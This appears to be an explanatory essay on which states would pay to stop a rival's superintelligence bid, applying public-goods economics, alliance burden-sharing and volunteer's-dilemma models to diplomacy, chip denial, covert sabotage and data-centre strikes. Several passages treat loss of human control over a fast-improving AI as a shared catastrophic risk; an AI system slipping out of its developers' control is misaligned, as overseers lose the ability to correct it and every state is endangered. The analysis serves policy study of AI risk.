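# Which States Would Pay to Stop a Rival AI Project

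## What it means to stop a rival's AI project, and who gains

An AI bid is an attempt by a state, or by a firm under its protection, to gain decisive power over others through advanced AI. Most discussion of such bids concerns the United States and China, and the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Other states would have good reason to want a bid stopped, but those that stopped it would lose money, trade and perhaps lives, while much of the benefit would go to states that had contributed nothing. Which states would accept those losses depends largely on what stopping the bid would achieve.

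### Why other states might fear a bid

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of the fear and distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most respects, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from the worst outcomes. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection too, leaving the fate of every rival to one government. This could happen, for instance, if AI could locate every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile.

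Hendrycks and his co-authors think a lead of some months could grow into something like this through AI that does AI research. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if that sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival that began slightly behind would end up very far behind. They also think people would probably lose control of the AI during such a sprint, because the work would move too fast for anyone to check.

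An outside state therefore has a reason to act whether or not the developers keep control of a powerful AI. Losing control would endanger every state's survival, and if they keep it, they can use the AI against their rivals, whose survival would also be in danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the same structure in its game-theory model of the race, where the leader completely dominates the follower if its AI does what the leader wants, and the follower bears the full ruin if it doesn't.

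The argument rests on some large assumptions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share the worry and add the danger of war, but they also report doubts. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. They also find it not obvious that China is racing. Still, governments act on what they believe, and American rhetoric gives foreign governments reason to believe that the United States is racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, and President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe one possible future as a "US National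 Project", a full AI bid in which Washington races to advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide.

### The means, and who bears the cost of each

AI restraint means holding the most dangerous AI development below an agreed or imposed limit. Enforcement costs are everything a state gives up or suffers to keep a rival below that limit: money, lost trade, lives, retaliation, and lost political support at home. These costs rise steeply from one means of enforcement to the next, and who bears them changes too.

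**Diplomacy** requires the least sacrifice of the ways to stop a rival's project. The parties make concessions and, if the limit binds both sides, forgo building some AI themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a purely voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could verify what the other was doing in secret.

**Trade denial** means refusing to sell the rival what its project needs, above all advanced chips. Little of the cost appears in a government budget, because most of it falls on the firms that lose a customer, on other states in the supply chain that must join in for the denial to work, and on whichever industry the rival retaliates against.

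**Covert sabotage** means secretly damaging the project through cyber operations or insiders. It costs far less than a war, but it requires intelligence services that few states have. The saboteur risks retaliation if the target finds out, and the target may also retaliate against someone else by mistake.

**Open attack** ranges from undisguised cyberattack to the bombing of data centres. Between rivals at peace it would usually be a preventive attack, one meant to stop the other side from becoming stronger later, when it is not about to attack. Open attack can kill people and risks a wider war, and the harm can fall on frontline states, those within easy reach of the target's retaliation. Gulf states suffered such harm in 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon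 data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March and disrupted financial and consumer services across the region. Amazon sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues build their central proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the threat to climb this ladder. The name follows the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that frontier AI needs huge data centres, which are visible to rivals and cheaper to damage than to protect. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that knows this, they reason, will expect sabotage before its bid succeeds, so it will hold back, or let inspectors in to show that its data centres run only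 ordinary services. Under the proposal, states would also make their ladders of escalation clear in advance and put large data centres far from cities, to keep the threat from causing a war by accident.

Timing matters more in stopping an AI project than in a nuclear standoff. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the prize needed to tempt a nuclear state to strike first grows with the destruction it would suffer if the strike failed. A state that has already lost the AI race may have nothing left to retaliate with, so sabotage has to come before the project is finished. The saboteur therefore needs good information about the project. Barnett and Scher point out that security at the leading AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states look in and do damage, which is a narrow range. Other critics doubt that sabotage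 would work at all, or that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centres.

Another gap concerns who bears the burden of sabotage. Under MAIM, a government should expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project intolerable. But since one willing rival is enough, each rival can hope that another will act.

### Public goods and free riding

Suppose a street lamp for a dark lane with ten houses would cost $600, and each household would pay up to $100 for it. Together they value the lamp at $1,000, so it is worth buying. But no household will buy it alone, and each can reason that it will get the light for free if the neighbours pay. If they all reason this way, nobody will buy the lamp.

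Economists call the light a public good because it reaches people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. People who use such a good but leave others to pay for it are free riding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, finds the same incentive in AI safety, where each developer can leave the others to pay for precautions even when all agree that the precautions are worthwhile. But if one household on the lane valued the light at $700, it would buy the lamp by itself, and nine others would use it for free.

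Stopping an AI project harms its owner, who can punish whoever took part, whereas buying a lamp for a shared lane leaves nobody there worse off. A state that free rides on stopping a project therefore saves its share of the money and also avoids the risk of punishment.

### Two kinds of protection

Stopping a bid has two distinct benefits, which writers on AI policy often treat as one.

One benefit of stopping a rival's AI project is protection from domination by the target, the state running the project. Every other state gets this protection, although a close ally of the target may not value it much. The target does not benefit, because it hoped to dominate the others.

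The other benefit is protection from an AI that nobody controls, and the target gets this protection too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the danger as non-excludable, meaning that even the winner of the race cannot escape it.

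A little algebra shows why this matters for the bill. Let *p* be the chance that the developers lose control, *C* the harm to a state if they do, *D* the harm to an outside state if they keep control and dominate it, and *V* the value of that success to the developing state. Then:

- the outside state's expected loss from the bid is (1 − *p*)*D* + *pC*
- the developing state's expected gain from it is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*

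The expected harm from loss of control, *pC*, counts against the project in both states' payoffs, while the domination term counts for it in the developer's payoff and against it in the outsider's. If people come to think loss of control is more likely or would be worse, both states move towards restraint. If they come to think AI will confer more power, the developer wants more strongly to continue the project and the outsider wants more strongly to stop it.

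Roussel and colleagues use 15% as the risk that racing ends in catastrophe. With that figure, and *V* set at 1, the bid is no longer worth making for the developer once *C* exceeds 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times the value of winning. This calculation is cruder than their own model because it assumes that the developer is otherwise sure to win, and that if it holds back it keeps what it has today. A developer that expects its rival to keep racing will accept more risk, because holding back then means losing. Their model allows for this by including the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Depending on the conditions, both states pause out of self-interest, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In another case the leader pauses and the state behind takes the opportunity to race, so the project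 that needs stopping isn't always the most advanced one.

Who should be willing to pay depends heavily on whether states fear domination or loss of control over the AI. When other states fear domination, the target contributes nothing and fights back, so outsiders bear all the enforcement costs and probably need the expensive methods. When the fear is loss of control, the target might also pay, perhaps more than anyone else, since it would be giving up its own project. Other states can then rely largely on evidence and bargaining. Free riding remains a problem because each developer would still prefer that the other hold back.

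Who gains also depends on what the payer does next. If a state sabotages its rival's project and continues its own, it protects itself from domination. Third states gain much less, because a different power may now dominate them and somebody may still lose control of an AI. They would have little reason to share the cost unless the payer accepted the same limit on its own project.

At present, fear of domination looks like the stronger motive. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, but they concede that the room for a self-interested halt still appears limited.

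### Where AI power lies in December 2026

The strongest public models are American. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four. China leads among open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

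The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which bear more directly on sabotage. All these figures cover only released models, and a laboratory's unreleased models could matter more to a worried rival.

### Three answers to who would pay

One answer is size, because a very large state may get so much of the total benefit that it would rather pay alone than go without, like the household that values the lamp at $700. If this is right, we should expect the United States or China to pay even when it gains nothing beyond its share of that benefit, and smaller states to hold back even when the danger is close to them. We should also expect a large state to become less willing to pay as its share of world power shrinks.

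Another motive is private gain. A state pays when acting against a rival's project also brings it something it need not share, such as sales for its own firms, a longer lead for its own AI project or a weakened enemy. Such a state should prefer the means that benefit it most over those most likely to stop the project. It should lose interest when the private gain ends, and a great power with nothing of its own to gain would not pay at all.

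The last is exposure, which has two kinds with opposite effects. Exposure to the threat is how much a state would lose if the rival's project succeeded, and it should make even a small state willing to contribute to stopping the project. Exposure to retaliation is how much the state would lose if the target hit back, and it should make a frontline state object to an attack even on a project it fears.

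The United States is large, has AI firms to favour and would lose a lot if a Chinese bid succeeded, so an American decision to pay would fit all three answers. Cases where a small state paid or a frightened neighbour objected are more informative.

No state has yet openly attacked a rival's AI project to restrain it. The nearest events are the data-centre strikes of 2026. NDTV describes Iran's as the first deliberate wartime targeting of commercial data centres, and reports that American or Israeli forces hit one in Tehran the same month. Analysts in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) connect such strikes with the growing strategic role of AI. But the Gulf sites were cloud facilities that served banks and businesses, and Iran struck them during a wider war. Covert sabotage may have happened without outsiders learning of it. American controls on chip exports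 to China provide direct evidence about trade denial, but the evidence about sabotage and open attack comes from analogies, chiefly with nuclear programmes. Much of the field, including MAIM, relies on the nuclear analogy, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents. The analogy probably makes open attack look easier than it would be, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when others bombed their nuclear sites, while both of the leading AI powers have them.

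## Size: when one state gains enough to pay alone

A household that values a street lamp at $700 will buy it for $600 whatever the neighbours do. The economist Mancur Olson drew a general rule from cases like this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and most arguments that the largest states pay for the world's public goods start from that rule.

### Olson's rule

Take a good that costs *C* and is worth *V* to a whole group. If one member gets a share *F* of that value, its own gain is *F* times *V*, and it will pay the entire bill by itself when

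*F* × *V* > *C*

On the lane, the lamp is worth $700 to the keen household and $100 to each of the nine others, so *V* is $1,600 and *F* is about 44% for the keen household. If all ten households valued the lamp at $100, *F* would be 10% for each, and none would meet the condition.

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for the public good alone. Such a group can get the good without any organisation. In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes, so they may or may not strike a deal. Olson thought very large groups would get nothing unless somebody punished members who didn't pay or rewarded those who did. Few states could do much about a rival's AI project, so they form either a privileged group or an intermediate one.

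In a privileged group, the largest member pays a disproportionate share for the good. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. The largest member can threaten to buy less unless the others contribute, but it would suffer most if it carried out the threat, so the others have little reason to believe it.

The share *F* can mislead, however. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, relays John Chamberlin's objection that extra beneficiaries don't reduce anyone's gain when one person's use of a good leaves no less for others. Suppose ten more households move into the lane, each valuing the lamp at $100. The keen household's share drops from 44% to 27%, but it still values the lamp at $700 and will still buy it. Shares matter when the members must divide something fixed, like the profits of a cartel.

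A great power does not gain less from protection against domination by a rival just because its share of the world economy shrinks, so a shrinking share alone is no reason to expect it to stop paying. It would have a reason to stop if its gain fell, if the cost rose, or if it could hope to leave the job to another state that had grown strong enough.

### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

A lamp is either bought or not, but states can choose how much defence to buy. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) examines how much each ally would buy, using two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, as an example.

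For example, let *Q* be the two states' total defence effort, and suppose it is worth 60 ln *Q* to Big Atlantis and 30 ln *Q* to Little Atlantis. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of effort adds less value than the one before. The state that supplies a unit pays 1 for it.

- One more unit is worth 60/*Q* to Big Atlantis, so on its own it would buy until *Q* reached 60.
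- One more unit is worth 30/*Q* to Little Atlantis, so on its own it would buy until *Q* reached 30.

If they ally and keep up these efforts, the total is 90. The last unit is then worth only two thirds to Big Atlantis and one third to Little Atlantis, but each unit costs its supplier 1, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting once the total falls to 60. Little Atlantis would keep cutting until the total reached 30, so it drops out altogether. Big Atlantis ends up supplying all 60 units and paying the whole cost, though it gets only two thirds of the benefit.

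The alliance also ends up with too little defence. One more unit costs 1 and is worth 90/*Q* to the two states together, so the best total for the pair is 90. Going from 60 to 90 would cost 30 and benefit them by about 36.5. But Big Atlantis would get only about 24 of that, so it won't pay the 30 alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was to share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as the benefit. If Big Atlantis pays two thirds of every unit and Little Atlantis one third, each wants exactly 90 units. States that wanted to enforce AI restraint could divide the financial cost this way beforehand. Dividing the retaliation seems harder, since the target chooses whom to hit.

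The imbalance is less extreme in the full model than in this example. A state that has already spent heavily values its remaining money more, so the small ally may still contribute something. Olson and Zeckhauser also expected the imbalance to disappear in all-out war or extreme insecurity, when governments don't reduce their own efforts as their allies grow stronger. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. If governments saw an AI bid as that kind of emergency, free riding would be less of a problem than the example suggests.

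In their model, a "larger" state is one that places a higher value on the good. It might do so because it has a big economy or because it borders the enemy. A small, frightened state that paid heavily would therefore fit the model, but it would count against the simpler claim that the biggest economies pay.

### What the alliance data show

Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that the study began in the mid-1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, asked him and Olson for an argument that would get the NATO allies to spend more. They concluded instead that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect, which disappointed their superiors.

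The figures for 1964 seemed to support them. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. In the United Nations, countries with larger economies tended to pay a larger percentage of their assessed contributions, sometimes over 100%, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 members in 1961.

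Their strongest evidence came from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, for which members had agreed in advance what percentage each would pay. Larger economies gave a smaller share of their income, with a correlation of −0.54. Under a different rule for sharing costs, the larger of these same states had given a larger share, much as the theory implied. The test was imperfect, though, because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe and brought money to the host countries, most of which were small.

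The sample of fourteen countries is also very small. Without the United States, the NATO correlation is only 0.36, too weak to rule out chance. Leaving out Portugal instead raises it to 0.73. Portugal had one of the smallest economies in the alliance but spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, much of it to keep its African colonies. Private motives like this can hide the effect of size or be mistaken for it.

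Later tests with more data have given the theory less support. *Free-riding in alliances* estimates how each of the smaller NATO members changed its military spending between 1956 and 1988 when American spending grew, and when Soviet spending grew faster than American. The great majority did free ride, but the larger members of this group did so no less than the tiny ones. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, studied 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's economic output free ride.

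Alley's result is the more damaging, because it suggests that NATO may have been unusual. A narrower claim survives, which is that a member much larger than the rest may carry much of the burden while most of the others contribute little. Zeckhauser sees the same pattern in the coalition against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The European members were more vulnerable to the group's terrorism than the United States was, but they contributed very modestly by comparison. If that reading is right, size mattered more than exposure to the threat.

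### One successful attempt is enough

Allies' contributions to defence roughly add up, so ten divisions from five countries are worth about as much as ten from one. Stopping a single AI project is different, because one successful operation can be enough, while several weak ones may achieve nothing.

*Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) explains the distinction the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983 between weakest-link and best-shot goods. The safety of a round island behind a dike is a weakest-link good because it depends on the lowest stretch of the dike, so the islander who does least sets the level of protection for everyone. A medical breakthrough is a best-shot good because it depends on the best research team, and everybody benefits from its success. Once one team has succeeded, further effort by the others is redundant.

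Arce and Sandler think real cases are usually milder than either extreme. They place the prevention of nuclear proliferation among the "better-shot" goods, where the largest effort counts most but smaller ones still help. In their numerical example, one country supplies two units of effort and a second may add one unit or none. The second country would give up 2 to supply the extra unit, which would raise each country's benefit by 2, so it would break even while the leader gained 2. An ally that could offer intelligence or an airfield to a saboteur might likewise have no reason to volunteer but no strong reason to refuse if asked.

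Sabotage and open attack fit this description fairly well, which strengthens the case for size. Only a few states have the intelligence services or weapons to make a serious attempt, and many small contributors could not easily replace them. Trade denial is closer to the island dike, since one supplier that keeps selling can undo the refusal of the rest. The same is true of a lasting worldwide limit on AI development, since Arce and Sandler list treaty enforcement among the goods that depend heavily on the weaker contributors. A great power acting alone might stop one data centre and still be unable to keep every other project below the limit.

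### When several states could act

When more than one state could supply a best-shot good, each may wait for another to do so. Olson noted in a footnote that this can happen in a privileged group because every member may gain enough to pay alone. He thought the members were unlikely to make this mistake permanently, but a government watching a rival approach a decisive AI may not have time to correct it.

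The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose that *N* equal states would each gain *b* if any one of them stopped the project, and that whoever stops it pays *c*, which is less than *b*. They decide at the same time, without consulting one another. Each state would prefer that another stop the project, but would rather stop it itself than let it succeed.

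If the states are alike and cannot agree on who should go, the natural solution is for each to act with some probability. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Each state must be indifferent between acting and waiting, or it would simply do whichever was better. Let *q* be the chance that any one state holds back. Then:

1. Acting brings *b* − *c* for certain.
2. Waiting brings *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 states hold back too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1).
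3. The two are equal when *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).
4. The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

The table gives results for a cheap operation, which costs a quarter of what each state would gain, and an expensive one, which costs four fifths.

| States able to act | Cheap: each state acts | Cheap: nobody acts | Costly: each state acts | Costly: nobody acts |
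|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 20% | 64% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 5% | 76% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 2% | 78% |

Adding potential volunteers makes it *less* likely that any state volunteers, but the cost of the operation matters far more than the number of states. The chance that no state volunteers for a cheap operation never rises above 25%, however many could act. For a costly operation, that chance is already nearly two in three when only two states could act.

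Real states are not equal, and in this model the state with the larger net gain from acting is, oddly, the one that acts less often. Suppose that two states would each gain 100 if the rival project were stopped, and that acting would cost the keen state 20 and the reluctant one 50. The keen state is indifferent between acting and holding back only if the reluctant one holds back 20% of the time. The reluctant state is indifferent only if the keen one holds back 50% of the time. The reluctant state therefore acts with probability 80% and the keen one with probability 50%, because each state's probability of acting depends on the other's costs and gains.

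Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, give good reasons not to take this prediction literally. The unequal game also has an equilibrium in which the strongest player always acts and the others never do, and this equilibrium is the stable one if players gradually adopt whatever has been working. They tested this on 252 students in Zurich. One player could steal 50 units from each member of a group, and any victim could pay to have everyone's money returned. In some groups this cost any victim 25 units, while in others it cost one "strong" victim 25 and any other victim 35.

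A fairly small difference in cost was enough to settle which victim would act. When the victims were equal, each acted 47% of the time in pairs and 24% of the time in groups of five. When one was stronger, with a lower cost of acting, that victim acted 88% of the time in pairs and 73% in groups of five, and the weaker ones nearly always left it to the strong one. In groups of five, the strong victim's rate rose to 84% over the last five of fifteen rounds.

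This result gives some support to the idea that the strongest state would act, but the students had advantages that governments would lack. They knew from the instructions that one player had a lower cost, they could practise for several rounds, and the thief could not retaliate against whoever intervened. States considering sabotage may disagree about which of them is best placed to do it, and the one that acts first may face retaliation.

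The fear that a larger group will fail more often has weaker support. Przepiorka and Diekmann's equal groups of five got their money back about as often as the equal pairs, because the extra people made up for each person acting less often. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game only once, in groups of between three and about a hundred, and their willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily with group size. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* models a version in which effort improves the chance of success without guaranteeing it, and finds that extra players can make success either more or less likely. Sabotage of a data centre would surely be uncertain in this way.

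### Hegemonic stability theory

Olson's privileged group became the basis for a theory of world order in the 1970s. The economist Charles Kindleberger studied the Great Depression and concluded in 1973 that a stable world economy needed "one stabilizer", a single state with the interest and the capacity to keep markets open and lend in a crisis. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) traces the idea to two periods, Britain's dominance in the late nineteenth century and America's in the middle of the twentieth. Trade was unusually open in both. The political scientist Robert Gilpin saw the same pattern but argued that dominant powers build international institutions to serve their own interests.

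These became known as the two forms of hegemonic stability theory. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, calls them "benevolent" and "coercive". A benevolent hegemon, or dominant state, pays for the public good and tolerates free riders, as Big Atlantis does. A coercive one makes others contribute, so smaller states could end up paying for an order that mainly suits the hegemon. The difference also affects who bears the burden of stopping an AI bid. A benevolent hegemon would carry out the sabotage and absorb the retaliation, while a coercive one might order its allies' firms to stop selling and leave them with the losses.

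Snidal's main objection was that the theory assumes its conclusion. A single dominant state is necessary only if no group of smaller states can act together, and he saw no reason to assume that. Suppose a good costs 60 and five states would each gain 25 from it. None will pay alone, but three can pay 20 each and still come out 5 ahead, even if the other two pay nothing. Those three are a k-group, the smallest set of states that would gain by supplying a public good together even if nobody else contributed. Each has a reason to stay, because if one left, the two still in the group would gain only 50 between them, less than the good costs. Snidal used simple models to show that a hegemon's decline might even leave the whole group better off and divide the costs more fairly.

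The arithmetic doesn't determine which three of the five states should pay, and each would rather be one of the two that don't. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, find that this conflict is central to joint leadership, because several combinations of leaders can be stable and the states disagree about which to choose. Joint leadership can still work. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that a group of great powers took over the American role in the world economy in the mid-1970s.

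Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) offered another reason an international order might survive the decline of the state that founded it. States that deal with one another repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish cheating, and institutions make this easier by setting out rules and exposing states that break them. Other states can keep these institutions running, even if a hegemon may have to pay to build them.

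Other critics doubted that the goods were public. John Conybeare pointed out that a state can shut a particular country out of its market, and that a very powerful state may do better by exploiting weaker ones with tariffs than by keeping trade free. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that such critics overstated their case. Her answer to Conybeare, as Stone and colleagues summarise it, was that a hegemon that cares about its reputation may refrain from exploiting others. Gowa also defended the emphasis on a single leader. She argued that a small group may find cooperation much harder than Snidal's arithmetic implies, because each state must guess how the others will respond and knows things that they don't. She thought the theory's worst flaw was that it neglected politics among states with no government above them.

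The historical evidence does not support the strong version of the theory. Stone and colleagues describe it as "rather thoroughly discredited", with mixed results on trade and disputed ones on war. They still think the distribution of power matters, and in their model it changes both the kind and the amount of cooperation. A very large leader gathers a few partners that contribute a lot, while a weaker leader gathers many that each contribute a little.

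### Two great powers, one of them the target

Hegemonic stability theory assumes one dominant state, so it fits awkwardly in a world with two. If a minor power made an AI bid, the United States and China would each have the resources to stop it, and they would face a two-player volunteer's dilemma. But they are also the states most likely to make such a bid. When the danger is domination, the bidder is no longer among the states that might stop it, which leaves only one state of comparable size. That makes it clearer who should act and removes much of the volunteer's dilemma.

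NATO is a closer precedent than the theory's usual examples, because it too faced an enemy of roughly its leader's rank, and the leader paid the most. But the United States paid for an army to deter the Soviet Union, which is different from attacking a project inside a great power's territory. In Olson's terms, the remaining power's gain, *F* times *V*, may be enormous, but *C* now includes the target's retaliation, which can be severe when the target is equally large. A state large enough to gain from stopping a small state's project may therefore not be large enough to stop a superpower's.

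The remaining power could try to coerce third states into sharing the cost, but the target could coerce the same states not to. Some of them would also be the target's allies. Stone and colleagues exclude a target's allies from the possible contributors to sanctions, but note that what those allies can do still affects whether the sanctions work. This would be a serious problem for China if the United States were the target, because many of the richest economies are American allies. Whether China would pay at all is a separate question.

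A k-group of middle powers could conceivably deny trade to the target without either giant, if those powers control supplies that the target cannot replace. Sabotage or attack by such a group is much less plausible, because the strongest state is best able to carry it out and the middle powers would have little protection from retaliation.

Keohane's argument applies poorly to an AI bid, because repeated dealings restrain a state only if it expects them to continue on similar terms. A state that gained decisive power would no longer need to fear punishment for having cheated. Olson and Zeckhauser made a related point about NATO when they argued that the United States could not credibly threaten to disarm to make its allies pay, because losing its own independence would be irreversible. Institutions would have to restrain a state before it gained decisive power, while inspections and trade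 penalties could still change the outcome.

If the danger is loss of control over AI, Snidal's objection becomes much stronger, because both great powers would gain from restraint and the target would again have reason to contribute. Neither could keep the world safe by halting alone if the other's project continued, but together they could stop the two largest sources of danger. They would form a k-group of two in which neither could openly leave the job to the other. Each could still cheat in secret, and Gowa's point about what states don't know about one another applies especially to a contest between hidden AI projects.

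## Private gain, threat and retaliation as reasons to pay or refuse

A small ally may spend heavily for its own reasons, as Portugal did to keep its African colonies. The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors added such motives to the theory of public goods.

### The joint-product model

A joint product is an action that yields both a public good and a private gain for the state that takes it. Sandler and Cauley (1975), in *On the Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that some defence spending is an impure public good, because its benefits can be divided up and allies can be excluded from them. For example, troops who guard one border cannot also guard another, and a government can keep its troops at home when an ally asks for them. A state that leaves defence to its allies goes without this part of the protection, so it has a reason to spend something on its own defence however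 much they spend.

A private gain can reverse the order of payers in the example of Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Their total effort *Q* was worth 60 ln *Q* to the big ally and 30 ln *Q* to the little one, each unit cost its supplier 1, and Big Atlantis supplied all 60 units. Now suppose that Little Atlantis's own effort, *q*, brings it a further 20 ln *q* that nobody else shares. Perhaps its patrol boats also protect its fishing grounds. Then:

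- One more unit is still worth 60/*Q* to Big Atlantis, so it tops up the total to 60 whenever Little Atlantis supplies less than that.
- One more unit is now worth 30/*Q* + 20/*q* to Little Atlantis. When *Q* is 60, the first term is one half, so Little Atlantis adds units until 20/*q* is also one half. That happens when *q* is 40.
- Big Atlantis supplies the other 20.

Little Atlantis now contributes twice as much as Big Atlantis, though the shared protection is still worth only half as much to it. But the two states have no more protection than before, because Big Atlantis has cut its contribution by the 40 units that Little Atlantis added. The total rises only if the private gain is large enough to make Big Atlantis stop contributing. With a gain of 40 ln *q*, Little Atlantis would supply 70 units by itself.

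If Big Atlantis had the private gain of 20 ln *q* instead, it would raise its effort from 60 to 80. A private motive therefore adds most to the common protection when the state that has it would have paid anyway. Private motives also make the protection less reliable. Little Atlantis, for example, would go back to contributing nothing if it lost its fishing grounds.

*Easy Riders and Public Goods* (1984), by Richard Cornes and Sandler, develops the general model and recommends it for estimating how much military spending an ally will want. John Conybeare and Sandler tested it on the two alliances that divided Europe before the First World War, in *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914* (1990). They found some free riding, but more often a country treated its allies' military effort as a complement, a reason to do more itself, which pure free riding cannot explain. Big Atlantis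 instead treats its ally's effort as a substitute and does less.

Armies of that period protected their own country's borders first, so the private part of the benefit was probably large. It would be smaller for a nuclear arsenal that deters attacks on a whole alliance. *Economics of alliances* (Sandler and Hartley, 2001), a research review, accordingly relates how allies share burdens to weapon technology, strategic doctrine, the threats they perceive and the alliance's membership. How a state stops an AI project should matter in the same way, because some methods bring that state much more private gain than others.

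### What a state could gain for itself by stopping a rival's AI

The most obvious private gain is a longer lead for the state's own AI project. American leaders openly want one. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's promise that the United States is leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so", and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A state with this motive has a strong reason to stop its rivals without restraining itself. If it accepted a common limit on AI development, the others could catch up to that limit and its lead would disappear.

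A state that wants to acquire the rival's technology also has little reason to restrain itself, since stolen methods are most useful to a government that plans to build on them. This motive favours spying over bombing, because a destroyed data centre has nothing left to copy. It can even be a reason to let the rival's project run longer, since a spy service that is learning from the project every month may not want to end it.

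A state that wants to win the rival's customers can more easily accept limits on its own AI. Most customers want ordinary AI services, which would stay legal under a limit on the most dangerous systems, so the state could still profit from the competitor's absence. But a state motivated by sales will be tempted to block the rival's harmless products as well as its dangerous ones. It may also avoid measures that hurt its own exporters, such as its chip makers.

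Prestige is the only one of these four gains that self-restraint could increase. A government might gain prestige by winning the race or by leading an international effort to end it. If it led that effort, it would look better accepting the same limit as everyone else.

A target has more reason to resist if the state threatening it would continue its own AI project, because giving in would then mean losing to that state. This also makes the demand harder to enforce. If the threatening state would stop too, giving in means that neither side gets a decisive AI.

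### When states might attack over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make war more likely. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and considered three scenarios in which states might go to war over it. They concluded that war was unlikely, but thought a state was more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

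Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes:

1. the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
2. how well the various preventive measures would work
3. what those measures would cost
4. how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, whether that means war or extreme demands from the rival once it is stronger

The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will come fast, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to fight. To attack, leaders must also believe they would succeed without setting off a general war that could destroy them anyway. Few situations would meet all these conditions, which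 makes the low estimate plausible.

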